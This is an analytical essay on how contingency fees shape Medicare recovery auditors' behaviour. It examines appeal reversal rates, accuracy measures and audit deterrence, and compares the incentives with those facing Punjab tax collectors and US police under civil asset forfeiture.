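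CMS also defines underpayments narrowly. Under its 2025 statement of work, a service billed at too low a level, such as 30 minutes of therapy billed as 15, is an underpayment, but a service the provider forgot to bill is not. If this definition also applied in 2022, a supplier that delivered a wheelchair and a cushion but billed only for the wheelchair would not have counted as underpaid. Errors in equipment bills may also tend to produce overpayments rather than underpayments, because a missing doctor's order can make an entire payment improper, while no missing document entitles the supplier to more than the listed price.

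These explanations make a very low figure plausible in Region 5, but they do not explain all the differences between the firms. On outpatient hospital bills alone, Performant restored about $4 for every $100 it collected, while Cotiviti restored between $14 and $45 in its three regions. On doctors' bills the firms were much closer, at about $4 for Performant and between $2 and $6 for Cotiviti. The outpatient gap shows that the type of bill is not the only thing that matters, but it does not prove that Performant looked less hard, because the hospitals and the review topics also differed between regions.

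The auditors' choice of topics could also produce such a gap. Auditors propose most topics themselves, and at the same fee rate they earn more from an hour on a topic that yields $1,000 in overpayments than from an hour on a topic that yields $300 in underpayments. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this diversion of effort. Somebody would have to check a random sample of paid equipment bills for errors in both directions to find out how many underpayments the auditors missed. The auditors cannot do this in their ordinary work, because the law forbids them to select bills at random except to establish an error rate.

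The imbalance had shrunk but not disappeared by fiscal 2024. Auditors identified $486.64 million in overpayments that year and recovered $382.21 million, according to CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025). In Region 5 they identified $46.55 million in overpayments and about $90,000 in underpayments, or 19 cents in underpayments for every $100 in overpayments. In the other regions, that figure ranged from $5.57 to $11.77. These totals exclude money that Medicare saved because hospitals expected audits and billed more carefully.

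### Reporting fraud costs the auditor money

Auditors read thousands of medical records, so they are well placed to notice fraud. Under the 2025 terms, an auditor that finds credible signs of fraud must report the provider to CMS and to the inspector general of the health department. CMS pays nothing for the report, and the auditor may lose fees by making it.

Investigators interested in a hospital can ask CMS to suppress its bills, which bars the auditor from reviewing them for a year at a time. The auditor must stop work on those bills at once. It may not send the hospital the results of a finished review, and if it is already discussing a finding with the hospital, it must close the claim. It cannot charge a fee for a bill that was suppressed before the finding reached the company that collects the money. The three-year limit may run out during the suppression, in which case the auditor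 loses the claim permanently.

Suppose an auditor has 500 open claims against a hospital, averaging $2,000 each, and begins to suspect that the hospital is inventing patients. At a 15% fee, the auditor could earn up to $150,000 by treating the claims as ordinary mistakes. If it reports its suspicion and investigators suppress the claims, it may earn nothing. The government could recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act, but the auditor gets no share of that money for its report.

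CMS has good reason to keep auditors away from suspects, because a letter demanding repayment could alert a fraudulent hospital to the investigation. CMS could remove the auditor's conflict of interest by paying for work already done when investigators take over. The 2025 terms instead rely on a duty to report, quarterly meetings with fraud investigators, and a monthly count of referrals. CMS could not tell from a low count alone whether an auditor had found little fraud or had kept quiet about it.

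### When auditors decline the work

Any rule that makes wrong claims less profitable also makes the contract less attractive to bidders. Suppose an auditor does 100 reviews at $100 each, finds 40 overpayments of $2,000 each, and loses four of them on appeal. With a 15% fee that it refunds on lost appeals, it makes a profit of $800. A penalty of $300 per lost appeal would turn this into a loss of $400, and the firm would not bid. If CMS also raised the fee to 16%, the firm would make $320 and might bid. A stricter contract is therefore possible in this example, but CMS has to pay a higher fee.

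Medicare's fees rose after the early national contracts. Contract rates in 2009 were 9.0% to 12.5%, and by 2018 average fees for reviews of medical records ranged from 13% to 36.34%. Auditors may have demanded more in return for stricter terms, but they had also lost their most profitable reviews, and a firm that handles smaller claims needs a larger share of each. Even at the higher rates, one existing auditor declined to bid again under the terms CMS offered, according to Mills. He warned that removing the remaining hospital reviews could threaten the whole program.

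Congress also told CMS to use recovery auditors for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a payment for each member, adjusted for the member's diagnoses. Firms did not find the work viable. CMS attributes this to the different payment structure, the narrow range of errors an auditor could pursue, and the lack of a time limit on appeals. An auditor paid only after the appeals are over could wait indefinitely for its fee. CMS instead uses other contractors to check the insurers' records.

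Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes that states run with federal money, has a similar requirement, but 34 states and the District of Columbia are fully exempt. Some are exempt because they had trouble finding a contractor, and others because so many of their Medicaid patients are in private managed-care plans that an auditor would have few bills to review. Of the 16 states that run a recovery audit program, 12 may depart from at least one federal rule. Colorado, Hawaii and West Virginia may exceed the limit on contingency fees, which lets them attract a contractor by offering it a larger share of the money it recovers.

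## What appeal reversal rates show and hide

A fee refund discourages only the errors that appeals catch. Published figures for how often Medicare's auditors get a claim wrong range from under 4% to 72%, and much of the difference comes from using different denominators.

### Five levels of appeal

A hospital that disputes an auditor's finding can appeal through up to five levels. CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare for Fiscal Year 2014* lists the time limits and the minimum amount in dispute for each level that year.

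| Level | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that processes Medicare's bills | 120 days | 60 days | None |
| 2 | A separate contractor | 180 days | 60 days | None |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | 60 days | 90 days | $140 |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | 90 days | None |
| 5 | A federal district court | 60 days | No limit | $1,430 |

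Medicare normally starts collecting 41 days after it demands repayment. An appeal delays collection only through the first two levels, so a hospital that appeals to a judge may have to pay first and wait for a refund.

Appeal statistics leave out findings that auditors reverse before any appeal, while still discussing them with the hospital. When the American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals in early 2014, half said an auditor had reversed a finding at that stage.

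### Four error rates from one year

In fiscal 2013, providers (hospitals, doctors and suppliers) appealed 500,629 findings for the first time. According to Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*, that was 30.7% of all overpayment findings, which implies a total of about 1.63 million. Gennett, a lawyer who summarized the same CMS report, writes that 151,645 findings were overturned.

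| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals as a share of all findings | 151,645 of about 1.63 million | 9.3% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals at every level | 151,645 of 836,849 | 18.1% |
| Reversals as a share of findings first appealed that year | 151,645 of 500,629 | 30.3% |
| Findings that an outside checker disagreed with | 100% minus the 96.4% accuracy score | 3.6% |

The 18.1% rate is low partly because CMS counted some findings more than once. If a hospital loses at the first two levels and wins before a judge, all within a year, CMS records three appeals and one reversal, a 33% rate, even though the hospital gets its money back. Gennett concluded that providers' true success rate was probably higher than 18.1%. The 30.3% rate avoids the double counting but is also imperfect, because some of the year's reversals concerned findings that providers had first appealed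 in earlier years.

Unlike the other three rates, the accuracy score also covers findings that nobody appealed.

### Where the 72% came from

The American Hospital Association cites a much higher number, according to HealthExec's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy*. It claims that hospitals overturned 72% of the recovery audit decisions they appealed. Its source is a 2012 report by the health department's inspector general, *Improvements Are Needed at the Administrative Law Judge Level of Medicare Appeals*.

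The 72% in that report is the share of third-level hospital appeals decided in fiscal 2010 in which the judge ruled fully for the hospital. It excludes disputes that ended at the first or second level, and it includes appeals of payment decisions by Medicare's other contractors. The national recovery audits had started only in 2009, so the figure is weak evidence about recovery auditors.

The hospital association's own survey also found a 72% reversal rate. Ober Kaler, a law firm, reported that hospitals surveyed in late 2012 had appealed over 40% of denials and won 72% of the appeals decided by then. Becker's Hospital Review reported the same rate for early 2013, when three-quarters of the appealed claims were still undecided.

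Hospitals in the survey said in early 2014 that they had appealed 50% of denials and won 66% of the time, with 63% of the appealed claims still undecided. If the 66% again refers to decided appeals, hospitals had so far overturned about 12% of all denials. That share would rise to 33% if they won the undecided appeals at the same rate.

The inspector general found in 2013 that providers had appealed only 6% of 1.1 million findings from 2010 and 2011. DecisionHealth reported that they won 44% of those appeals, or less than 3% of all findings. California Healthline presented the result as evidence that the auditors were more accurate than their critics said. But providers may have disagreed with some of the findings they didn't appeal.

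### The money in fiscal 2022

CMS also publishes what became of the money. The figures for fiscal 2022 are in CMS's appendices for that year.

| Item | Millions |
|---|---|
| Overpayments collected | $464.74 |
| Underpayments restored to providers | −$41.94 |
| Overturned at the first level of appeal | −$115.70 |
| Auditors' fees | −$72.94 |
| CMS's administrative costs | −$13.42 |
| Returned to Medicare's trust funds | $220.74 |

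First-level reversals equal about 25% of collections, but the two amounts come from different sets of findings, so this percentage doesn't measure the share of the auditors' collections that was wrongly taken. CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare for Fiscal Year 2016* explains that CMS counts money in the year it changes hands, regardless of when the auditor made the finding.

Suppose that providers always win back 20% of the money an auditor collects, and that they do so one year after it is collected. The auditor collects $100 million in its first year and $50 million in its second. Reversals are 0% of collections in the first year and 40% in the second, because the $20 million won back from the first year is compared with the second year's smaller collections. The auditor was equally accurate in both years. Calculating a true cohort rate would require following every finding made in one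 year until its last appeal ended.

The 25% also omits what providers won at higher levels of appeal. In fiscal 2021 the same ratio was 15%, according to CMS, with $52.72 million overturned and $345.76 million collected. These totals don't show whether the auditors became less accurate in 2022 or reviewers decided more old appeals.

### Appeals by level and type of bill

The appendices also count appeals. "Provider won" in this table includes partial wins, and the last column leaves out appeals that reviewers dismissed or sent back.

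| Level, fiscal 2022 | Appeals | Provider won | Share of all | Share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,466 | 24,269 | 42% | 45% |
| 2 | 12,444 | 4,468 | 36% | 37% |
| 3 | 8,764 | 2,655 | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Dismissals matter most at the third level, where judges dismissed about a quarter of the appeals. Adding the rows together could count the same finding more than once.

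At the first level, providers won 50% of appeals over hospital and nursing facility bills, 50% over doctors' bills, and 30% over medical equipment. In fiscal 2013, by contrast, appeals reversed 60% of equipment decisions and 11% of those on hospital and other institutional bills, according to The Hospitalist.

RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reports that providers partly or fully won 56% of almost 20,000 first-level appeals for 2019. That rate was 38% in fiscal 2021 and 42% in 2022. The drop since 2019 may reflect a change in who appealed rather than more accurate auditing. Equipment suppliers, who win less often, filed 38% of the first-level appeals in 2022. If they filed a smaller share in 2019, that year's rate would have been higher even if the auditors were just as accurate.

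### Same reversal rate, different precision

Consider two auditors that each make 1,000 claims. The first pursues large hospital bills, and the second pursues small bills from equipment suppliers.

| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong claims appealed | 90 | 90 |
| Right claims appealed | 70 | 70 |
| Claims overturned, all of them wrong | 80 | 80 |
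| Reversal rate, all claims | 8% | 8% |
| Reversal rate, appealed claims | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |

CMS could not distinguish these auditors by their appeal records. Hospitals appeal nearly all of the first auditor's mistakes, while suppliers leave most of the second's unchallenged. If auditors must refund their fees on decisions overturned on appeal, the second auditor still keeps its fee on 320 claims it got wrong, compared with 20 for the first.

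The suppliers may be sensible not to appeal small collections. An appeal that costs $300 in staff time and succeeds 60% of the time is worth filing only if more than $500 is at stake. Medicare's figures partly fit this explanation. In fiscal 2022, hospitals and nursing facilities filed 36 first-level appeals for every 100 collections, and their average collection was about $5,400. Equipment suppliers filed 26 per 100, with an average of about $850, and doctors filed 22 per 100, with an average of about $1,100. Doctors appealed less often than equipment suppliers even though their collections were larger, so size isn't the only influence.

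A provider can win an appeal even if the auditor made no mistake with the evidence it had. A hospital might find a missing doctor's order only after losing the money, or a doctor's office might add a billing code it had left out. CMS argues that the auditor was right about the bill as submitted, and that such cases belong in a separate category. This is a fair defense of the auditor's care, but if the patient needed the treatment and the paperwork now proves it, Medicare was not owed the money. A measure of money wrongly taken should therefore still count the reversal.

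CMS has not published how many reversals are of this kind. It says providers can often correct doctors' bills this way, and those bills had the highest reversal rate in fiscal 2016, at 65.2%, compared with 37.5% for hospital and other institutional bills.

Results also depend on who hears the appeal, since judges may depart from the CMS guidance that auditors must follow. Results vary even within a level. In fiscal 2022, first-level reviewers in one region ruled at least partly for the provider in 67% of appeals over hospital and other institutional bills, compared with 31% in another region. The first region may have had worse auditors, worse bills or more lenient reviewers, and the counts can't separate these explanations.

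### What it costs to contest a claim

Appeals over short hospital stays overwhelmed the judges. HealthExec described a two-year backlog, and a hospital survey reported by Becker's Hospital Review found that judges had missed their 90-day deadline in 84% of appeals.

A hospital at this stage is often waiting for money Medicare has already taken. HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018) notes that hospitals that win get no interest or reimbursement for the cost of responding to the auditor. On a $10,000 claim, a two-year wait at 5% interest costs the hospital about $1,000 even if it wins.

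Hospitals also need staff to handle the audits. In the last quarter of 2014, 53% of the hospitals surveyed spent more than $10,000 on this work and 8% spent more than $100,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals have 69% overturn rate when appealing RAC claims*. The figures come from hospitals campaigning against the program. They also include the cost of answering requests for records, so they can't be used to calculate the cost per appeal.

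In 2014 CMS offered to pay hospitals 68% of the disputed sums if they dropped their appeals over short stays. The hospital association had also sued over delays in deciding appeals, and in 2018 a federal judge ordered the health department to clear the backlog by the end of fiscal 2022. The department has since cleared it.

The settlement paid hospitals sooner but didn't decide the disputes. Both sides accepted 68% to avoid more delay and expense, so the figure doesn't mean 68% of the findings were wrong. Settlements also change the reversal rate among the remaining cases. Suppose 500 of 1,000 equal claims settle at 68% and hospitals win 200 of the other 500. The reversal rate for decided appeals is 40%, but hospitals recover 54% of the disputed money.

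Counting dismissed appeals would cut the fiscal 2016 reversal rate from 41.9% to 16%. CMS reported that providers won 56,724 of 135,492 decisions, and it listed another 214,562 appeals separately as dismissed. Nearly all the dismissals concerned bills from hospitals and other institutions. Settlements probably account for many of them, and others may have been appeals that hospitals withdrew in order to bill the stay again as outpatient care. The hospital association warned that such withdrawals could distort its own success-rate figure, after members reported 13,000 of them in less than a year.

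### The claim that few findings are overturned

Defenders of the auditors cite the share of all findings that are reversed on appeal. When CMS reported 9.3% for fiscal 2013, a coalition representing the contractors said the report showed the program's success. The figure is correct and more informative than the win rate among the minority of cases that reach a judge. But it depends on how many providers appeal, and that number changed quickly.

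| Fiscal year | Share of findings appealed | Reversals as a share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| 2013 | 30.7% | 9.3% |
| 2014 | 59% | 25% |

The counts in the 2011 row come from HME News' *CMS publishes RAC results* (2013), and those in the 2014 row come from CMS. The last row exaggerates the increase because in February 2014 CMS stopped auditors from requesting new records. Auditors made far fewer findings that year, while appeals of older findings kept arriving. Pooling 2013 and 2014 gives about 14%.

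That is still nearly five times the 2011 rate. The auditors may have become less accurate, but the low figure for 2011 also reflects how few providers had appealed. Early figures are also often too low because appeals take time to arrive. CMS first reported that providers had appealed 14% of the findings from its 2005–2008 trial, and later raised this to 22.5%, according to HomeCare.

Suppose that all the reversals in fiscal 2013 were justified and concerned findings made that year. If every unappealed finding was correct, 9.3% of the auditors' findings were wrong. If unappealed findings were wrong as often as appealed ones, the error rate was about 30%. Providers presumably appeal their strongest cases first, which would put the rate between these two figures, although wrong findings over sums too small to be worth appealing would raise it. The small share of findings overturned therefore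 doesn't establish that few were wrong.

Critics are wrong to treat the share of appeals that auditors win as their accuracy rate, because providers don't appeal every finding. RACmonitor's columnist wrote that auditors' loss of 56% of first-level appeals in 2019 sounded like an accuracy rate of 44%. He gives a total of 35,000 denials, and even if all the appeals concerned those denials, providers overturned about a third of them at the first level.

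### Checking a random sample

Measuring precision requires a random sample of all an auditor's findings, including those nobody appealed, but the sample need not be large. If a checker agrees with 95% of 1,000 sampled findings, the sampling error would rarely exceed about 1.4 percentage points.

CMS's outside contractor already takes monthly random samples. In fiscal 2014 it reviewed 4,812 claims, including some for special studies, and every auditor scored at least 91%. CMS calls the contractor's decisions independent but doesn't say whether reviewers know what the auditor decided. A reviewer who has just read a nurse's reasons for denying a bill may be inclined to agree. CMS could prevent this by removing the auditor's decision from the file and mixing in bills the auditor had approved, so that reviewers couldn't infer the decision from a bill's presence in the sample. Reviewing the approved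 bills would also show how many errors the auditor missed.

The auditors' accuracy scores are hard to reconcile with the appeal results. Auditors collected money on 208,770 bills in fiscal 2022, and even the lowest regional accuracy score, 96.79%, would imply only about 6,700 errors among them. Yet first-level reviewers ruled fully for the provider 21,547 times. Timing is unlikely to explain the gap, because the number of bills was almost the same the year before. The 2021 accuracy scores don't help check this. Those scores and the review counts in CMS's tables match the figures RACmonitor gave for 2019, which suggests that somebody copied the old tables.

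New documents could explain part of the gap, and so could reviewers who overturned correct findings. The checker and the auditor may also have read the rules the same way. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 findings, and 300 of them depend on a reading of the hospital admissions rule that judges reject as too strict. In another 30, the auditor misread the medical record. A checker who shares the strict reading would count only those 30 as errors and give the auditor a score of 97%, while a judge would count 330 errors, for a precision of 67%.

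Hiding the auditor's decision from the checker would not help here, because the checker would still apply the same reading. An outside checker can reach a different result, as the independent reviewer of California's rehabilitation denials did during the trial. CMS could send part of each random sample to administrative law judges, including findings that no provider had appealed, and publish the judges' results beside the contractor's score. Judges also disagree with one another, so at least two would have to decide each case separately.

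## Natural and randomized experiments

Even a perfect check of an auditor's claims would not show what hospitals do differently because they expect an audit. Measuring that requires comparing hospitals that faced more auditing with similar hospitals that faced less. Economists have made such comparisons for Medicare's auditors, tax collectors in Pakistan and American police.

### Hospitals on either side of a border

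If the hospitals that Medicare's auditors review most heavily later admit fewer patients, the audits may be the cause, or the auditors may have picked hospitals that were already changing. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing neighboring hospitals, using records of 4.5 million audits that Shi obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

Four firms each audited one region of the country, and the borders between regions followed state lines. In 2011 Medicare let the firms start challenging hospital stays as unnecessary, and some were far more aggressive than others. In one of Shi's examples, the auditor for Oklahoma reviewed 1.44% of one hospital's admissions, while the auditor for Kansas reviewed an average of 5.42% at hospitals within 100 miles of it. Shi compared groups of neighboring hospitals like these before and after 2011.

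An auditor could still have singled out particular hospitals near the border. Shi therefore predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in the same state, which reflects how aggressive the auditor was in general. Before 2011, admissions on the two sides of the borders followed similar trends.

For each extra percentage point of admissions that auditors reviewed in 2011, hospitals admitted 1.9% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6%, while longer stays changed little. Admissions stayed down in 2014 and 2015, after Medicare had sharply cut back the audits. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 1.5% average fall in all admissions over the five years is within the margin of error.

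### Savings the auditors were not paid for

Shi's dollar figures are Medicare's savings per hospital by 2015 from one extra percentage point of auditing in 2011. They depend on how much of the reclaimed money Medicare kept, so Shi calculated them both with and without the 68% refund from the 2014 settlement offer.

| Per hospital, by 2015 | Medicare returns 68% | Medicare keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
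| Reclaimed from past bills | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Saved on later admissions | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Cost of the audits | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Savings per dollar of cost | $24 | $29 |
| Share due to deterrence | 89% | 72% |

The auditors earned a percentage of the recovered payments (first row) but nothing for the savings from deterrence (second row), and deterrence reduced their future fees. The recovered-value metric therefore left out most of the benefit as well as the harms. Officials also counted only recovered payments when they judged whether the program was worth its cost.

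These shares describe the effect of slightly more auditing and may not hold for the whole program. Shi also extrapolated her results to all hospitals and estimated savings of about $9.3 billion from 2011 to 2015, but this required what she calls fairly strong assumptions.

Audits raised hospitals' administrative costs by 1.5% in 2011 for each extra percentage point of auditing, and costs returned to normal after about a year. By 2015 the added costs had reached $455,000 for the average hospital, or between $178 and $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Some of these costs fell on hospitals that had done nothing wrong, because 57% of auditors' manual reviews in 2011 found no error.

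Shi thinks most of this money went into one-time investments, because hospitals' costs would have stayed high throughout the audits if they had spent it on answering requests for records. More heavily audited hospitals were also more likely to install or upgrade software that checks a patient's record against insurers' rules while doctors are still deciding whether to admit the patient. Hospitals may have kept using the software after the audits slowed, which would help explain why admissions did not recover. The three-year look-back may also have kept admissions down, because a hospital that relaxed its admission standards in 2014 might have had to repay Medicare later.

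The $24–29 figure overstates the gain to society, because a dollar that Medicare saves is usually a dollar that a hospital loses. In *MVPF Appendix to "Monitoring for Waste"*, Shi estimated how much hospitals and patients together lose for each dollar the government gains. By 2013 they lost about $1.50, which included the dollar itself and roughly 50 cents in other costs, mainly compliance. The audits are therefore worthwhile if the government can spend the dollar on something worth more than $1.50 to the public. Shi cites an estimate of $1.63 for ordinary Medicare spending, so the program narrowly passed this test.

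If only the reclaimed payments were counted, the loss per dollar gained would be $8.05, because the same compliance costs would be compared with much smaller savings. An official who had only the recovery totals and the hospitals' complaints could reasonably have concluded that the program should end.

The result depends on how missing an admission affects a patient's risk of death. The loss per dollar would rise from $1.50 to $2.31 if missing an admission slightly raised that risk, and would fall to 67 cents if it slightly lowered the risk. Shi took both effects from another study, in which neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

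### Patients who arrived after midnight

To test whether these audits harmed patients, Shi used the two-midnight rule of 2013, which protected a stay from them if it crossed two midnights after the patient reached the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. crosses the second midnight after 25 hours, while one who arrives at 1 a.m. needs 47 hours. The two patients may be equally ill, but the hospital has more reason to worry about an audit of the later one.

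Shi compared patients who came to Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who came in the three hours after midnight, using data from both before and after the rule began. She found no sign that hospitals had cheated by recording earlier arrival times or by stretching stays past a second midnight.

Once the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight. The share they placed under observation, a form of outpatient care inside the hospital, rose by the same amount. Patients who arrived after midnight were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Shi then sorted patients by how sick they appeared on arrival. Admissions fell most, by about a quarter, among patients in the middle of that range, and even they did not return more often.

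This is good evidence that the hospitals were not turning away people who badly needed a bed, but the change in care was fairly small. Hospitals moved the patients on the margin from inpatient care to observation instead of sending them straight home. The switch still saved Medicare money, since hospitals near the regional borders received an average of $1,671 for an observation stay in 2010 and $5,640 for an inpatient stay.

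Return visits are also an imperfect measure of health, because a patient who dies at home does not come back and the Florida records did not include deaths outside the hospital. Shi found no increase in deaths in a separate analysis of hospitals near the borders, but she calls that result only suggestive because Medicare's billing data are unreliable for identifying emergency visits. The border hospitals had also cut back on non-emergency admissions, which the Florida comparison does not cover. Shi argues that harm should appear first among emergency patients because they tend to be sicker.

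Neither comparison tests the effect of contingency fees. All four firms earned them, and Shi compared hospitals that faced more audits with hospitals that faced fewer. A hospital that expects to lose the payment for a short stay has the same reason to avoid the stay whether the auditor earns a fee or a salary. Some of the Florida hospitals may have been responding to Medicare's bill processors, which took over reviews of short stays in 2013.

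However, the fee may have led to the auditing itself. Audits increased more than sixfold between 2010 and 2012, and a salaried agency might have expanded more slowly, though we can't tell from the study.

It also doesn't measure precision. Hospitals might have stopped billing for some stays that the rules allowed, to avoid a dispute. Their patients would have been no worse off and Medicare would have saved money, but the hospitals would have given up income they were entitled to.

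### Paying tax collectors a share in Punjab

*Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2015) reports a trial in Punjab, Pakistan, that randomly assigned 482 property-tax units to one of three performance-pay schemes or to a control group. One scheme rewarded collectors only for revenue, while the other two also rewarded them for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. Random assignment makes it possible to isolate the effect of collectors' pay, which was not possible with the historical evidence on tax farming.

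After two years, units with performance pay had raised about 9.9% more revenue (9.4 log points) than the control group. Revenue had also grown in the control group, and Khan and colleagues estimate that it grew 46% faster under performance pay. Units with pure revenue pay raised the most, about 13.8% (12.9 log points) more than the control group.

Almost all of the extra revenue came from a small number of properties that collectors began taxing at their true value, far above their recorded value. Most owners in the performance-pay areas paid no more tax than before, but they reported paying higher bribes.

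To see how one pay scheme can do both, suppose two owners each owe 1,000 rupees in tax, but the collector has undervalued their houses and bills them for only 400. Each owner saves 600 rupees and would pay the collector up to that much to keep the arrangement. Hiding the true value is risky for the collector, especially if the house is conspicuous. Now suppose the government starts paying him 20% of any extra tax he collects, which would be 120 rupees per house if he billed the full amount.

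| | Modest house | Conspicuous house |
|---|---|---|
| Tax the owner avoids | 600 | 600 |
| Bribe needed to cover the collector's risk | 100 | 500 |
| Smallest bribe he accepts on a salary | 100 | 500 |
| Smallest bribe he accepts with the commission | 220 | 620 |
| Outcome with the commission | A larger bribe | The full tax |

The owner of the modest house still saves money by bribing the collector, but the bribe has to make up for the commission the collector gives up. For the conspicuous house, a bribe would now cost the owner more than the tax, so they don't make a deal and the government collects the full amount. In the example, a bribe remains possible whenever the tax avoided, minus the commission on it, is more than the collector's risk. A higher commission would rule out more bribes, up to the 100% share that Becker and Stigler proposed.

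Khan and colleagues interpret the results as this kind of collusion. A collector might also demand a bribe from an owner who already pays the right amount of tax, threatening to overvalue the house otherwise. Either case could produce a report of higher bribes, but the owner in the second case is a victim.

Adding taxpayer satisfaction and assessment accuracy to the pay formula achieved little. Collectors with those extra rewards raised less money than collectors paid for revenue alone, at about 7.7 log points above the control group if the three schemes were of equal size. Taxpayers in the pure-revenue areas were only slightly less satisfied, and assessments there were only slightly less accurate. Khan and colleagues therefore found no strong case for the more complicated formulas. The extra measures may have achieved little because neither directly counts bribes, and an owner who pays 220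 rupees to avoid 600 in tax might report being satisfied.

The additional tax in this trial was owed, so a check of the new assessments would have shown high precision. The main side effect was a payment that did not appear in any official record, which Khan and colleagues learned about only by asking taxpayers.

### When police keep what they seize

In the United States, police can seize cash, cars and other property they suspect is connected to a crime. Under civil forfeiture, the government can then keep the property without convicting its owner. The case is against the property, so the owner has no right to a public defender and usually has to sue to get it back. Few owners sue, and some in Illinois had to post a bond of at least $100 to contest a seizure, according to *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019).

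Most states let police departments keep at least half of the proceeds. The money can be especially attractive because departments can spend it with little oversight. Makowsky and colleagues quote a Missouri police chief who described it as "kind of like pennies from heaven".

In 1984 Congress created equitable sharing, a program that let local police process seized property through the federal government and get back up to 90% of its value, later reduced to 80%. The program made little difference in Texas or Florida, where state law already let police keep everything, but a large difference in California and New York, where they had kept nothing. Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2017), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, compared counties in 38 states from 1977 to 1992 to see what changed where police gained the most from the program.

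Reported crime fell by about 17% in those places relative to the others, mainly because thefts and burglaries fell. When Kantor and colleagues gave more weight to larger counties, the fall was about 10%. Drug arrests rose by about 37%, but only from 1988, perhaps because departments needed time to set up drug squads. Road deaths rose by 18% to 23%. Kantor and colleagues suspect that police had moved from traffic patrols to drug cases, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, but had no patrol records to confirm it.

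In the larger counties, these estimates imply about 2,700 fewer reported crimes and almost eight more road deaths per county each year. Kantor and colleagues value a life at $9.6 million, the figure used by the US Department of Transportation. At that value, the fall in crime outweighs the deaths only if preventing an average crime was worth more than about $27,600. Most of the crimes were thefts and burglaries, so on this rough comparison the harm seems to outweigh the benefit, although both estimates are uncertain.

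The 1984 act also lengthened some prison sentences and changed the rules on bail. If states where police had kept little also responded more strongly to those changes, the changes may explain part of the fall in crime. Kantor and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for each state's earlier imprisonment rate. They also found no such pattern in Canadian crime data when they assigned made-up forfeiture rules to the provinces. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they can't fully separate the effect of forfeiture from that of the rest of the act.

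### Counties that took the money back

Baicker and Jacobson (2004), in *Finders Keepers*, matched seizures with county budgets in the 1990s and found that counties cut their police budgets the year after police seized more, so seizing more did not necessarily leave a department richer. For each dollar that police seized through the federal program, counties cut the next budget by an estimated $1.55, though the margin of error includes one dollar. For seizures under state law, the estimated cuts were 26 to 42 cents per dollar and could have been due to chance. Counties running deficits took back more.

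In the published version (Baicker and Jacobson 2007), the cuts only partly undid the incentive. In both versions, police responded to what they actually kept. According to the 2004 paper, departments made more drug arrests where state law let them keep more of the money, but only in states where counties left them most of it. A researcher who looked only at the legal percentage would therefore misjudge the incentive, just as someone who reads a contingency fee in a contract might not know what the auditor earns after refunds.

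The larger share also changed whom police arrested. Where police could keep more, a smaller proportion of their drug arrests were for selling drugs rather than possessing them. Baicker and Jacobson give an example from New York in the 1980s, when police set up roadblocks on the southbound side of a highway, where they could catch buyers carrying cash. A department that wanted to keep drugs out of the city would have watched the northbound side, which sellers carrying drugs used, but it would have seized less money.

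There was also some evidence of a benefit. Heroin prices rose, which Baicker and Jacobson take as a sign that more drug enforcement had made heroin more expensive to supply.

### Who gets arrested when budgets are tight

Makowsky and colleagues studied 31 million arrests in 36 states from 2002 to 2012. They tested whether local budget deficits affected arrests differently in states that let police keep seized property than in states that don't. A deficit gives a department more reason to raise money, but only if it can keep what it raises. Comparing arrests directly between the two groups would be unreliable because the states differ in many other ways.

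Makowsky and colleagues found that the relationship between deficits and arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs and drunk driving depended on how much police keep of what they seize. They found no such difference for white people, though prostitution arrests rose for all three groups. They describe these results as increases caused by deficits, but their estimates for drug arrests are better understood as the absence of a decrease. In states where police keep little, a deficit equal to 10% of local spending is associated with about 12% fewer drug arrests of Black people, while the number hardly changes in states where police keep more. Departments short of money apparently cut back on these arrests unless the arrests help to pay for themselves.

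The pattern could arise without officers being hostile toward Black or Hispanic people, although it does not rule out hostility. Makowsky and colleagues point out that police can catch people who sell drugs on the street more easily than people who sell to friends at home, and that Black sellers more often work on the street. Arresting students near a university might also bring complaints from parents and officials. A department that only wanted more revenue per hour would tend to arrest people with less privacy and less political influence. However, only five of the 36 states limited what police could keep, so something else about those five could affect the result.

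Revenue from fines and fees may draw police away from solving crimes. Goldstein, Sances and You (2020), in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service*, found that police solve a smaller share of violent and property crimes in cities that get more of their revenue from fees. According to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, the study covers 5,935 local governments, and the share of violent crimes solved falls by 6.1 percentage points for a 1% increase in revenue from fines and fees. The 1% probably means one percentage point of a city's total revenue, since a 1% rise in the fines themselves would be too small to have such an effect.

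For violent crime, the relationship was clearer in smaller cities, where officers are less likely to specialize and the same officer may investigate a robbery and write parking tickets. Cities weren't randomly assigned to depend on fines, and one with a weak tax base might both rely on fines and have an overstretched police force. Goldstein and colleagues used several statistical methods to address this, but their evidence is still less secure than evidence from a randomized trial.

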